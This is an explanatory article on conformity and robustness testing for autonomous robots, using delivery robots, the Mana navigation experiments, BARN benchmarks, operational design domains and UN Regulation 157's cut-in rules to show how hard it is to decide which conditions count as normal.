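# Conformity testing, robustness testing and situation coverage for autonomous robots

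## What do conformity testing and robustness testing ask?

Engineers use conformity testing and robustness testing on autonomous robots, such as delivery robots, farm vehicles and self-driving cars, which choose and carry out their own actions with little human supervision. In conformity testing, also called conformance testing, the tester checks whether a robot meets its specification under the conditions the specification covers. In robustness testing, the tester examines how the robot behaves when it receives invalid inputs or faces stressful conditions. Both come from software engineering, where it is usually obvious which kind of test is being run. This is often much harder to tell for a robot that works in the open among people, and the distinction matters because the same test run can count as a pass in one kind of testing and a failure in the other.

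### The parts of a test

Testing here means running the system and observing its behaviour. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) call this dynamic testing in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, which relates 247 papers on robot testing to the general theory of software testing. In static testing, an engineer examines the software without running it. The system under test is the robot, vehicle or software component whose behaviour the test examines. The tester has to decide what it includes, which may be the whole machine with its wheels and battery or only its path-planning program. The specification sets out what the system must do and under which conditions. Chur and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot whose written requirements include reaching the customers' tables by itself, not crashing into people and never exceeding 0.8 metres per second.

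A test case consists of a precondition, a test input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. For the restaurant robot, the precondition includes the robot's starting position, its map of the room and its estimate of its own position. The test input is whatever the tester then applies to the system, which can range from a couple of numbers for a small function to a simulated room with people in it for a robot. Guiochet (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems in Simulation*, treats the input of a simulated robot test as a world together with a mission, both of which a program can generate. A simulated world never fully matches the real one, but Guiochet reports that simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs in a ten-year history of one robot's navigation code. This result covers only one code base and bugs that developers had already found.

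A test oracle is the rule or procedure used to decide whether a run passed. For a function that adds two numbers, the tester can check the result by arithmetic. A restaurant robot might drive repeatedly from the kitchen to a table, past chairs and walking people, while observers record its travel time, success rate and any collisions. To judge whether the robot passed, the tester also needs limits, such as a maximum travel time. A run that does not pass is a failure, and the defect that caused it, such as wrong or missing code, is a fault.

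Testers cannot try everything, so they need a way to measure how much a set of tests has covered. A coverage criterion lists the elements that the tests must exercise, and coverage is the percentage of those elements that they do exercise. Guiochet illustrates this with three variables that each take the value 0 or 1. Two tests, 000 and 111, exercise every single value. Exercising every pair of values takes four tests (000, 011, 101 and 110), and exercising every full combination takes eight. A coverage figure means little without its criterion, because the tests 000 and 111 score 100% on single values, 50% on pairs (6 of 12) and 25% on full combinations.

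### The contrast in symbols

Let E be the set of all environments that the system could meet, where an environment x includes the inputs that reach the system as well as its physical surroundings. Let D be the part of E that the specification covers. Write S for the full requirement, that is, everything the specification demands, and R for a weaker requirement, such as reaching a safe state. The tester then has these questions to answer:

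- Conformity: does S hold for every x in D?
- Robustness: does R hold for every x in E that lies outside D?

R is weaker than S because any behaviour that satisfies S also satisfies R, but a robot that parks itself and waits for help may satisfy only R. Testers therefore don't need to check R separately inside D, provided that S includes the safety requirements. A system's nominal conditions are those it must handle with full performance. Stressful conditions are those at or beyond the limits of the nominal conditions.

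Both questions concern every member of a set, so one failing run answers either with no. Passing runs can establish a yes only if they cover the whole set. For a robot, even that would not quite be enough, because noise in its sensors and motors can make two runs in the same x end differently.

Conformity testing includes what Chur and colleagues call functional testing, in which testers derive their tests from the functional requirements. For robustness, *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, adopts the standard software-engineering definition, the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The specification defines what is correct only for x in D, so someone has to supply a standard of correctness for x outside D.

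For ordinary software, the usual substitute is to require that the program not crash or hang. Hutchison and colleagues, who tested 17 robots, autonomy systems and robotics libraries over five years, argue that this is not enough for a machine that moves. A vehicle may simply stop if its software aborts, but it can do a great deal of harm if its software keeps running and breaks the speed limit near people. In one case, they found a failure mode in which an unmanned ground vehicle could exceed its safety-critical speed limit. Their oracle therefore includes safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever the input, such as that the robot does not move while its emergency stop is on. Such an invariant is a natural candidate for R, and a tester can apply it without first settling whether x lies in D.

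Conformance also has a formal sense, common in work on cyber-physical systems (systems that combine software with physical parts), as a relation between a model and an implementation. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) requires a useful relation to transfer properties: if the implementation conforms to the model, and the model satisfies a specification, then the implementation satisfies it too. An engineer could then prove that a simple model of a car is free from collisions and apply the result to the car itself. Rausch and Oehlerking distinguish conformance checking, which compares a given set of observations with the model, from conformance testing, which also involves choosing which observations to make and deciding when there are enough. A single measured behaviour that the model does not allow refutes conformance, while any finite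 number of measurements that fit the model can only raise confidence in it. An implementation can easily conform to a model that permits all kinds of behaviour, but such a model is of little use.

### A function with a typed input

For a plain software function, the boundary between D and the rest of E is clear. Suppose the function that sets the restaurant robot's speed accepts a 32-bit integer, and its specification covers the values from 0 to 80, in centimetres per second. E then has about 4.3 billion members, and D has 81. The function conforms if the motors receive the matching command for each of these 81 values. For any other value, R might require the function to return an error code and leave the speed unchanged. A tester can run all 81 conformity cases, and for robustness would pick values likely to cause failures, such as −1 or the largest integer the type can hold. Two comparisons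 determine whether a value belongs to D, and no two testers will disagree about the result.

Ballista, an earlier tool from members of the same group, relies on this kind of clarity. As Hutchison and colleagues describe it, Ballista calls the functions of an operating system or a library with values from a dictionary of exceptional inputs, such as null pointers, the largest integer and NaN ("not a number"). The dictionary also holds ordinary values, such as small positive integers, because a function that rejects its first bad argument might never reach the second, so some tests have to combine good arguments with bad ones. Ballista tested 30 systems, including several versions of Windows, and found robustness failure rates above 10% in most of them. It also found 57 functions for which a single call with invalid arguments crashed the whole operating system. Testers can count such a crash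 as a failure without a detailed specification of the function. R was in effect the same for all the systems, which is largely why one dictionary and one oracle could serve so many.

Stress testing can have an equally sharp boundary when the stress is computational. In the software standards that Chur and colleagues follow, stress testing means pushing a system beyond its anticipated peak load, or giving it less memory or processor capacity than its stated minimum. Their example from robotics is RobTest, a tool that stresses single-arm robots by maximising the load on the processor. Testers can tell which side of the boundary a test is on because peak load and minimum memory are numbers, but there are no such numbers for weather and crowds.

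### A robot on a pavement

One example is a delivery robot that drives along pavements at walking pace and brings parcels to people's doors. Its specification covers dry and wet pavements. Requirement S is that the robot deliver the parcel to the right door within thirty minutes, keep to the pavement and touch nobody. Requirement R is that it stop without touching anybody and call a human operator.

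Suppose that the robot stops halfway and calls its operator. This is a failure on dry pavement with a clear path ahead, because S required a delivery, but it is a pass on sheet ice. The robot's motion might look the same in both recordings, so the oracle can return opposite verdicts only if the tester has already decided whether x was in D.

That decision is easy enough for sheet ice. It is harder for a pavement that was wet at noon and has begun to freeze by four o'clock, for one covered in wet leaves, or for a puddle deep enough to hide the kerb. An engineer could add a minimum friction value to the specification, and probably should, but the surface is only one feature of x. A dry pavement may also be crowded with forty schoolchildren, narrowed to half a metre by roadworks, or unlit at night. Taken literally, a specification for "dry and wet pavements" requires delivery within thirty minutes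 in all of these cases, which its author probably did not intend.

So D is no longer a list of legal values, and a program cannot check by comparison whether x belongs to it. The restaurant robot has a milder form of the same problem. Chur and colleagues put chairs and moving people into its functional test, which places them inside D. This is reasonable, since a robot that can only cross an empty restaurant is of no use to the waiters. But the requirement to reach the tables does not determine how many people may stand in the way before the test becomes a robustness test.

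Testing a delivery is more complicated than testing the speed function because conditions can change during the run. A delivery lasts for many minutes, and if rain turns to sleet, a run that began inside D may end outside it. Once the run leaves D, the robot is no longer required to deliver the parcel, only to stop without endangering passers-by. To judge the whole run, a tester needs to know roughly when it left D.

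### Adverse surroundings and the robot's own faults

Problems on a delivery can come from the robot itself as well as from its surroundings. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues at LAAS, a laboratory of the French research organisation CNRS in Toulouse, distinguish robustness from fault tolerance. They define robustness as providing correct service in adverse situations caused by an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of light that affects the sensors. Fault tolerance is providing correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a sensor malfunction or a software fault.

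To make a robot more robust in the LAAS sense, a designer may combine a camera, a laser sensor and a bumper, so that one detects an obstacle another misses. To make it tolerate faults, a designer may run two identical units side by side and compare their outputs, or add a watchdog timer that detects when a component has stopped responding. Testers check robustness by changing the robot's surroundings, but to check fault tolerance they have to damage the robot or at least simulate the damage.

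Lussier and colleagues arrived at this usage after noting that the Santa Fe Institute had recorded seventeen definitions of robustness from different sciences. The kinds of tolerance they distinguish include tolerance of adverse situations mentioned in the specification and tolerance of adverse situations that nobody expected. For the delivery robot, wet pavement is adverse, but it is in D because the specification includes it. A test in the rain is therefore a conformity test, even though a company advertising the result would very likely call its robot robust. Black ice would be an unexpected adverse situation.

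Lussier and colleagues' definition is also stricter than R. It requires correct service, meaning that the system does what it is there to do, so a delivery robot that stops on the ice and calls for help fails because it has not made its delivery. If a robot had to meet that standard throughout E, the boundary of D would no longer matter, because S would apply everywhere. No manufacturer could sensibly promise this for a machine in an open environment, so R is the requirement that testers can use.

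Lussier and colleagues concede that testers cannot always easily tell an adverse environment from a fault in the robot in practice, especially with input and output devices. Suppose the delivery robot's camera sends a washed-out image to the path-planning software. A low sun or a failing sensor could produce the same image. If only the planning software is under test, the image is an invalid input whatever its cause, and the test is a robustness test by the software-engineering definition. If the whole robot is under test, a failing camera is one of its own faults, so a test in which the camera fails and produces that image is a test of fault tolerance.

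## Why is it hard to say which conditions are normal?

The delivery robot's specification clearly covers dry pavement at noon and clearly excludes sheet ice. To classify the conditions in between, a tester needs a list of the features that matter, a limit for each, and a rule for cases where several are close to their limits at once. All three are hard to establish for a robot in an open environment, and even good limits can go out of date.

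### Features that nobody has listed

The speed function in the previous section had 81 legal inputs, but a navigation system has infinitely many. *Test aléatoire de la navigation de robots dans des mondes virtuels* (Sotiropoulos, 2018), a doctoral thesis from LAAS, describes the input domain of such a system as a hypothetical set of worlds the robot might meet, together with every mission possible in them. A short description can cover infinitely many conditions, as "every pavement with a slope below 5%" does, but an engineer can only write one using features that somebody has thought of.

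Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that when the delivery company Coco prepares to launch in a new city, its robots spend about a week driving around to map pavements, ramps and obstacles such as construction zones, poles and narrow paths. Walking around New York after a blizzard, Jones found piles of snow all over the walking paths and judged that a Coco robot would need legs to climb them, although the company has adapted it for snow and ice. An engineer who described winter by temperature, snow depth and friction could get all three values right and still miss a mound of shovelled snow left across the pavement.

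No model can include the whole world, so testers have to leave most features out. Sotiropoulos points out that if they leave out one that matters, their tests may never trigger the faults that depend on it.

### Scales without a natural break

Rain, slope and crowding vary continuously. Suppose the specification counts slopes of up to 8% as normal. The robot will behave almost identically at 7.9% and at 8.1%, but the tester must judge the first run by S, which requires a delivery, and the second by R, which requires only a safe stop. The engineer could have set the limit at 7% or 9% with about as much justification.

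Words such as "winter" also leave open which conditions count as normal. When heavy snow left many delivery robots stuck in Moscow, their operator Yandex said that it designs them to work in winter conditions too and fits them with winter tyres, according to Afisha Daily's *В Москве в сугробах массово застревают роботы-доставщики*. A robot that cannot get past an obstacle calls a remote operator. Whether the stuck robots failed depends on whether that snowfall counts as winter conditions.

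How long a condition lasts also varies continuously. For *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 km of data with a half-tonne robot in a subarctic forest over twelve months. They distinguish disturbances, which are short events such as a collision, from stressors, which act over a long period, such as accumulating snow. They place both on one continuous spectrum and list rain, wheel slippage and changes of light as possible examples of either. A limit on friction alone would treat the delivery robot's trip the same way whether it crossed a slippery patch in two seconds or spent the whole trip on slippery ground.

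### Mild conditions in combination

Even with a limit for every feature, a robot may spend much less time in normal conditions than the separate limits suggest. Suppose an engineer lists 20 conditions, such as slope, rainfall, light and crowding, and sets each range widely enough that the condition stays within it 95% of the time. If the conditions are independent, the fraction of time in which all 20 are normal together is

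0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If 20 independent conditions are each within their normal range 95% of the time, at least one is out of range about 64% of the time, and two or more are about 26% of the time. For all 20 to be normal at once 95% of the time, each would have to be normal about 99.74% of the time.

Real conditions are not independent. Snow, for example, tends to come with cold, ice, poor light and narrow paths. If the 20 conditions formed four independent groups of five, and the five in each group always left their normal ranges together, all 20 would be normal 0.95^4 ≈ 81% of the time. If all 20 always left their ranges together, the figure would be 95%, the maximum. Dependence can also lower the figure. If no two conditions were ever out of range at the same time, their 5% shares would add up to the entire time (20 × 5% = 100%), so one condition would always be out of range.

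The average number of conditions out of range is the same in all these cases, namely 20 × 0.05 = 1. So when dependence makes abnormal moments rarer, it also makes them worse:

| How the 20 conditions depend on each other | Time with all 20 normal | Average number out of range when any is |
|---|---|---|
| Never out of range at the same moment | 0% | 1 |
| Independent | 36% | 1.6 |
| Four independent groups of five | 81% | 5.4 |
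| All out of range together | 95% | 20 |

A tester who pushes one condition at a time past its limit would not reproduce any of the abnormal moments in the last two rows. Boxan and colleagues had this problem in the forest, where stressors and disturbances often compounded, so they could not easily isolate one variable and measure its effect.

Another weakness of separate ranges is that conditions can each be within their limits and still be dangerous together. Ignoring reaction time, a robot braking at speed v on a downhill slope s needs a distance of roughly v²/(2g(μ − s)) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.6 for dry pavement and 0.2 for wet leaves, the robot stops within 19 cm on dry, level ground, 23 cm on a dry 10% slope, 57 cm on level wet leaves, and 115 cm on wet leaves on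 the slope. The slope therefore adds 4 cm to the stopping distance on dry ground, but nearly 60 cm on wet leaves.

In this case the engineer could replace the two separate limits with a single limit on μ − s, because the physics is simple and well known. There is no such formula for the combination of a low sun, a school party and a half-closed pavement.

### Stress depends on the system

A low sun can wash out a camera image but hardly affects a laser scanner, which measures distance with its own light. Sotiropoulos left colour and texture out of the virtual worlds for Mana, an outdoor research robot at LAAS, because Mana perceives its surroundings with a laser scanner. Sotiropoulos notes in the thesis that both would have been relevant for a robot with a camera.

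Boxan and colleagues tested lasers, radar and cameras on the same vehicle in the same forest, and winter affected them differently. Bright snow makes it hard to expose a camera image correctly. Gusts of snow can disrupt software that relies on laser scans. The vehicle tilts on soft snow or mud, so its radar beam hits the ground. When the researchers tried to locate the robot on a map recorded in another season, the laser-based methods completed their runs, but the radar and camera methods were prone to fail. They were prone to fail even with some maps recorded in the same season.

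The set D of environments a specification covers therefore can't be copied from one robot to another. If the delivery company replaced its laser scanner with a cheaper camera, the phrase "dry and wet pavements" could stay in the specification, but a wet pavement facing the evening sun would be a much harder test.

### Situations that the robot brings about

One Monday in Chicago, a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement as they left their station to begin work. The company said a deployment error had made several of them change route at the same time, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). An engineer who measured crowding by counting pedestrians could have classed that pavement as normal all morning, because the crowd was made up of robots.

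A single robot can do something similar. In Moscow, a driver pulled a delivery robot out of a snowdrift, and it drove into another one a few metres later, according to Lenta.ru's *Москвичи пришли на помощь потонувшему в сугробе роботу-курьеру* (2026). A passer-by freed it again and walked with it to the crossing, returning it to the trodden path each time it turned off into the snow. Judged by the weather, the conditions were perhaps abnormal, but there was a usable path, and the robot was in deep snow because it had steered there.

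Because of this, a tester cannot fix every situation before the run starts. In Sotiropoulos's example, an obstacle should cross the robot's path. Nobody can know in advance exactly where and when the robot will pass, so the test program has to release the obstacle during the run.

### Places that change after release

In the forest studied by Boxan and colleagues, temperatures varied by 60 °C and more than a metre of snow accumulated in open areas. Deep snow changes how a place looks, and it also lifts and tilts the vehicle, so the sensors view the same spot from a different height and angle. Boxan and colleagues note that cities change less with the seasons because people clear away snow and leaves, but Jones's walk through New York suggests that a delivery company cannot count on this.

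Companies also change a robot's surroundings when they give it a new job. Jones reports that Coco's new model can leave the pavement for streets and bike lanes, where it may travel at up to 13 miles per hour (about 21 km/h). Limits derived from pavement traffic at walking pace would be of little use there.

### Measuring difficulty with Mana

If conditions are hard to classify by looking at them, a tester could try to classify them by results, and call a world stressful when the robot performs poorly in it. Researchers at LAAS tried such a measure on Mana. Their 2016 paper, *Virtual Worlds for Testing Robot Navigation*, rates a world's difficulty by whether the robot completes its mission, how long it takes and how much its path winds. Sotiropoulos's thesis describes the experiments in detail.

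The system under test was Mana's navigation software, about 35,000 lines of code that map the surroundings, track the robot's position and choose the next short arc to drive. A simulator supplied the sensors, the motors and the worlds. Each world measured 100 by 100 metres, and Mana had to cross it from corner to corner. The researchers varied one feature at a time. They covered a set percentage of flat ground with "trees" (1-metre cubes) or "buildings" (9-metre cubes), or deformed the ground and left out the obstacles. For each setting they generated five worlds and ran the mission five times in each, for a total of 2,345 runs and about 112 hours.

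For each setting, they computed the success rate and, for the successful runs, the median duration and median tortuosity, which is the average change in the robot's heading from one recorded position to the next. They labelled a setting very hard if fewer than 25% of its runs succeeded. They used k-means clustering to sort the remaining settings by the three measures, with half the weight on success. They labelled the settings in the cluster that contained the flat, empty world easy, and the other remaining settings hard.

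Settings with trees were easy up to 5% obstruction, hard between 5% and 7%, and very hard above 7%. Settings with buildings were a mix of easy and hard between 19% and 28%, and the researchers ran out of room for more buildings before any setting became very hard. At 8% obstruction, a world with about 800 trees was very hard, while one with about ten buildings was easy. The percentage of blocked ground is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the tester also states the size of the obstacles. Scale also mattered for the ground, where very hard settings began at a deformation value of 5.5 on the coarsest grid, 3.5 on a finer one and 2.5 on the finest.

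Mana's results fit a gradual decline, steep when the obstacles are small and numerous, better than a natural boundary between easy and hard worlds. The tree results come closest to showing a threshold, since only two percentage points separate easy worlds from worlds in which Mana failed more than three times out of four. But k-means would have produced cut-off points from a smooth decline too, because it divides data into groups whether or not there is a gap between them. The researchers chose the 25% limit for a practical reason, which was that they could not compute a representative duration from fewer successes. With buildings, the easy and hard labels overlapped across nine percentage points, and Sotiropoulos warns that five worlds per setting may be too few to locate the limits precisely.

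A single world was also hard to label. When Mana repeated a mission in the same world, the robot's position at a given moment differed between runs by several metres and sometimes by tens of metres, at every level of difficulty. In one world with 6% obstruction, the same mission could succeed or fail depending on the choices Mana made on the way. Mana plans only locally, so the robot can enter a U-shaped dead end and circle there until it finds the way out or runs out of time. Five runs can measure the success rate in such a world only in steps of 20 percentage points.

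Defining stress by the robot's own results is also circular. If D contains only the worlds in which the robot does well, a bad robot will have a small D but can still hardly fail a conformity test.

One of the Mana experiments illustrates this danger. It restored an old configuration fault that made the software plan for a robot of 0.84 by 0.45 metres, when the simulated robot measured 1.14 by 0.67 metres. The correct version had never collided. In the tree worlds, the faulty version collided on average 3.82 times in the 25 runs of an easy setting, 9.75 times in a hard one and 9.25 times in a very hard one. Measuring difficulty with the faulty version would have counted about 15% of the runs in the easy worlds as unsuccessful because of collisions, and might have moved some of those worlds into the hard group. The fault would then have made D smaller instead of producing failures inside it.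 Difficulty levels taken from the correct version were still useful for choosing tests, because the hard settings exposed this fault more than twice as often as the easy ones.

### Difficulty scores from other software

A tester can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring difficulty with other navigation software and then predicting it from the environment alone. Perille, Truong and colleagues did this for BARN, a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses, in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (2020). They generated these by smoothing random grids of filled and empty cells, and discarded any without an open path. Two widely used planners, DWA and E-Band, then each drove a simulated robot through every course five times, for 3,000 trials in total. They measured a course's difficulty as the average travel time per metre of path, with a 30-second penalty for each trial where the robot failed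 to reach the goal.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict this time from five properties of the course: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the average visibility, the tightness of the space, the winding of the path, and the number of times a circular scan switches between blocked and open directions. On a path 5 metres long, the prediction was off by about half a second. In 50 trials outside the simulator, on five new courses made of cardboard boxes, travel times rose with predicted difficulty. The fitted line had a slope of 0.96, where 1 would mean that measured time rises by the same amount as predicted time.

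The BARN score has an important advantage over the Mana labels. A tester can compute it before the system under test starts driving, so a fault in that system cannot change it. But the score does not set a boundary between normal and abnormal conditions. Perille and colleagues arranged the 300 courses in a continuous order from easy to difficult, and someone who wanted to call the first 200 normal would need another reason to draw the line there. The score also covers only the shape of fixed obstacles, so a pavement would get the same score in any light or weather.

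The score also depends somewhat on the software. In the physical trials, DWA did better than E-Band on the easy courses, but its travel time rose more steeply with predicted difficulty (a slope of 1.17 against 0.74). *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more striking difference from a later competition with BARN courses. All teams used the same model of robot with the same sensors and wrote their own navigation software. The winning team completed all ten of its trials on the first two physical courses but none of its five on the third, which the organisers considered extremely difficult. Another team completed three trials on the third course and none on the second. The organisers suspect a bug in that team's software, so the result is weak evidence about the difficulty of the courses, but it shows why a tester should not assume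 that a robot that passes a hard course will also pass an easier one.

The competition's organisers also had to change their standard for good performance. In earlier years several teams had come close to the maximum simulation score of 0.25, so the organisers changed the formula to reward faster driving and doubled the maximum to 0.5. They also gave the physical courses sharper turns and smaller gaps, because a team had finished all three the year before. A limit based on what is difficult for current software will keep moving as the software improves.

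### Drawing a line anyway

Engineers still need limits, because an operator has to decide on a snowy morning whether to send the robots out, and a tester has to know which requirement a run should meet. A rough limit can be enough if the people who set it say what it is for. Some cases are also clear even though others are doubtful. A robot that cannot deliver a parcel along a dry, empty pavement has failed, wherever its maker sets the limit for snow.

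Sotiropoulos mentions several such purposes. A tester may want to keep the robot within its operating range and avoid worlds that are too hard, may look for hard worlds to test robustness, or may start with simple worlds and make them gradually harder. For Mana, 7% tree cover could serve as an upper limit for the first purpose and a starting point for the second, but it isn't a fact about forests.

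*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) gives a good example of a line between normal and other conditions that has a stated purpose. In its method, the robot checks its path with repeated scans, and a statistical bound on collisions holds only if the errors in the scans are independent. The researchers tested the method in 324 nominal scenarios and in two harder sensor settings with 54 scenarios each. In the first harder setting, where the noise was stronger but still independent, the robot never collided but left 14 missions unfinished. In the second, the sensor had persistent errors that broke the independence assumption, and the robot completed no missions. The verification step stopped it in 52 of them, and planning failed in the other two. A simpler method with a fixed number of scans completed 30 of the same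 54 missions and collided in seven.

In this case, the line between normal and abnormal conditions comes from a mathematical assumption. The researchers state that beyond this line the bound is no longer valid and their results do not establish robustness, so a reader can tell what each result can be used to support. With persistent errors, the new method would fail a requirement to finish the mission but pass a requirement to stop without a collision. The simpler method would fail both requirements in seven scenarios.

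The delivery company could likewise set more than one limit for snow. It might promise customers deliveries in up to 5 cm of fresh snow, keep the robots indoors when the forecast exceeds 8 cm, and test them in 10 cm. These limits are compatible because they serve different purposes, and manufacturers of automated vehicles have to declare such limits anyway. For runs close to a limit, the tester can record whether the robot met S and whether it met R. Sotiropoulos's test platform kept the raw data of every run and analysed them afterwards, which allows testers to apply a new criterion without repeating the tests. If the company later lowered its limit from 5 cm to 3 cm, its testers could reassess the old runs in the same way.

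## Can a declared operating domain fix the boundary?

Makers of automated road vehicles declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which they intend an automated system to function. In the symbols used earlier, it is the manufacturer's written version of D. A tester can then look up whether 4 cm of snow is normal instead of guessing what "winter conditions" means. This works only to the extent that the manufacturer can describe the domain completely and the vehicle can detect when it has left it.

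### What goes into a domain

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes an operational design domain for farm machines and explains the concept through SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. The domain matters most at Levels 3 to 5, where the automated system carries out the whole driving task and nobody is watching the road to make up for a condition the designers forgot.

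ISO 34503, from 2023, is the international standard for describing an operating domain. The British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 is now a guide to implementing it, according to the reference list of *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025). ISO 34503 divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is the fixed surroundings, such as the type of road, its slope and surface, junctions and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, smoke or dust, and the quality of radio and positioning signals. Dynamic elements are the moving actors and the automated vehicle's own speed. Each category is divided into attributes, and the manufacturer sets a permitted value or range for each attribute.

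Regulators have considered asking for specific numbers. Draft EU rules for urban shuttles, which the European Commission (2021) circulated for comment, list minimum visibility in fog, maximum rainfall "according to an official definition", the deepest water the shuttle may drive through, and limits on snowfall, wind, brightness and temperature.

A domain statement for the delivery robot could look like this:

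| Part of the domain | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped public pavements and marked crossings; at least 1.2 m of clear width; slope up to 8%; surface dry, wet or under at most 5 cm of fresh snow |
| Environment | Daylight or working street lights; rain up to 5 mm per hour; air temperature from −5 to 35 °C; mobile data connection |
| Moving actors | Pedestrians, cyclists and dogs; at most ten people within 5 m; robot's own speed up to 6 km/h |

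This wording is much better than "dry and wet pavements" because it excludes the half-metre gap at the roadworks, the unlit street and the forty schoolchildren, all of which the old wording allowed. But it still leaves many cases undecided.

When the pavement that was wet at noon freezes at four o'clock, the air temperature is still within the permitted range, and the table does not mention ice. Whether the ice is inside the domain depends on how the company treats conditions it has not mentioned. If they are all allowed, the robot must deliver on black ice. If they are all forbidden, the ice is outside the domain, but so are a child on a scooter, a man carrying a ladder and another delivery robot, which would exclude a large share of ordinary trips.

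Other gaps come from how conditions are measured. If 1 mm of rain falls in three minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the rate during the shower is 20 mm per hour, four times the limit, but the hourly average is 1 mm per hour, which is within the limit. The company has to specify the averaging period. It also has to specify whether the robot leaves its domain and re-enters it within a second when it passes a wheelie bin that narrows the pavement to one metre over a length of half a metre.

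Wet leaves count as a wet surface and an 8% slope is permitted, so the robot must handle both together. By the earlier formula, it needs about 96 cm to stop there, compared with 19 cm on dry, level ground. The engineer can add a conditional limit, such as a maximum slope of 3% where leaves cover the pavement. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the University of Warwick research group WMG addressed the same issue by proposing wording for UN guidance to make clear that dependencies exist between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes. Writing down all of these dependencies would be difficult, because twenty attributes form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and somebody would have to decide whether each one needs its own limit.

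### Known and unknown hazards

A condition can be inside the domain and still be dangerous. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses this as "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from foreseeable misuse and harm from a system that works as built but whose design or sensing is not good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions. This division resembles Lussier and colleagues' distinction between robustness and fault tolerance.

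ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| Area | Delivery robot example | Purpose of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | Level, wet pavement at noon | Confirm that it stays harmless after each change |
| 2. Known, hazardous | Wet leaves on a slope above a crossing | Measure the risk, then check that a remedy has reduced it |
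| 3. Unknown, hazardous | Shovelled snow, before anyone had thought of it | Find such scenarios, so that engineers can treat them |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | An odd but harmless pattern of paving stones | None directly, though the search for area 3 also turns these up |

The aim is to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. For area 2, testers write down each known scenario, run it and judge the result. They can't write down the scenarios in area 3 in advance because those are unknown, so they rely on long trials in real traffic and randomly generated simulations. These methods can never show that area 3 is empty, so testers have to estimate how much remains in it by other means.

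These areas do not coincide with D and the rest of E. The leaves on the slope are a known hazard inside the robot's domain. An engineer can deal with them by giving the robot better brakes and a lower speed downhill, or by excluding wet leaves from the domain, which changes only the document. ISO 21448 accepts restrictions of use as a legitimate remedy, and they often are one. But leaves will still fall on the company's routes, so the exclusion reduces the risk only if somebody keeps the robots in during the autumn or if the robots can recognise leaves and stop in time.

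### A numerical line for cut-ins

Regulators have set a numerical boundary for one kind of event. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or cyclists. These systems must avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. In conditions that the specific clauses on stopping behind a stationary obstacle and on the risk of an imminent collision do not cover, they must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the copy of the regulation on Lexploria, a legal database.

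Annex 3 of the regulation models this driver. When a slower car moves over from the next lane, the modelled driver notices once the car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². The gap counts as dangerous if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds. A crash is preventable if the modelled driver would have avoided it, and a system that has a preventable crash fails.

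Let v be the closing speed, a the full deceleration and T the build-up time. The driver covers 1.15v of the gap before braking. During the build-up the gap shrinks by a further vT − aT²/6, and after it by (v − aT/2)²/(2a). Adding these up gives the smallest gap at which the driver avoids the crash:

d = 1.15v + vT/2 + v²/(2a) − aT²/24.

If an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, and d is 9.97 metres. The gap is measured when the driver notices, and the calculation assumes that the other car is fully in the way by the time the two could touch.

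| | Gap of 11 m | Gap of 9 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision at the start | 1.98 s | 1.62 s |
| Gap left when braking begins | 4.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Outcome for the modelled driver | Misses by about 1 m | Hits at a closing speed of about 14 km/h |
| Classification | Preventable | Unpreventable |

Both gaps are far shorter than the regulation's minimum following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, so the other driver has cut in sharply in both cases.

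A difference of two metres thus determines whether a crash counts as a failure or as excusable. Everyone who does the calculation will get the same answer, but that answer depends on the assumptions. The braking values assume a dry road with good grip. If a wet surface limited braking to 5 m/s², d would rise to about 11.1 metres, and the first case would become unpreventable too. The modelled driver also either does nothing or brakes as hard as possible, whereas a careful person who sees a car drifting towards the lane may well ease off the accelerator early and never need to brake fully.

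The regulation sets a second boundary for the same event. Under its clause on cut-ins, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds and the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and steady braking at 6 m/s². It applies later in the manoeuvre, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. If the car in the 9-metre case takes 0.7 seconds to drift from the first reference point to the second, the gap is still 5.1 metres by then, so the automated car must avoid a crash that the modelled human could not.

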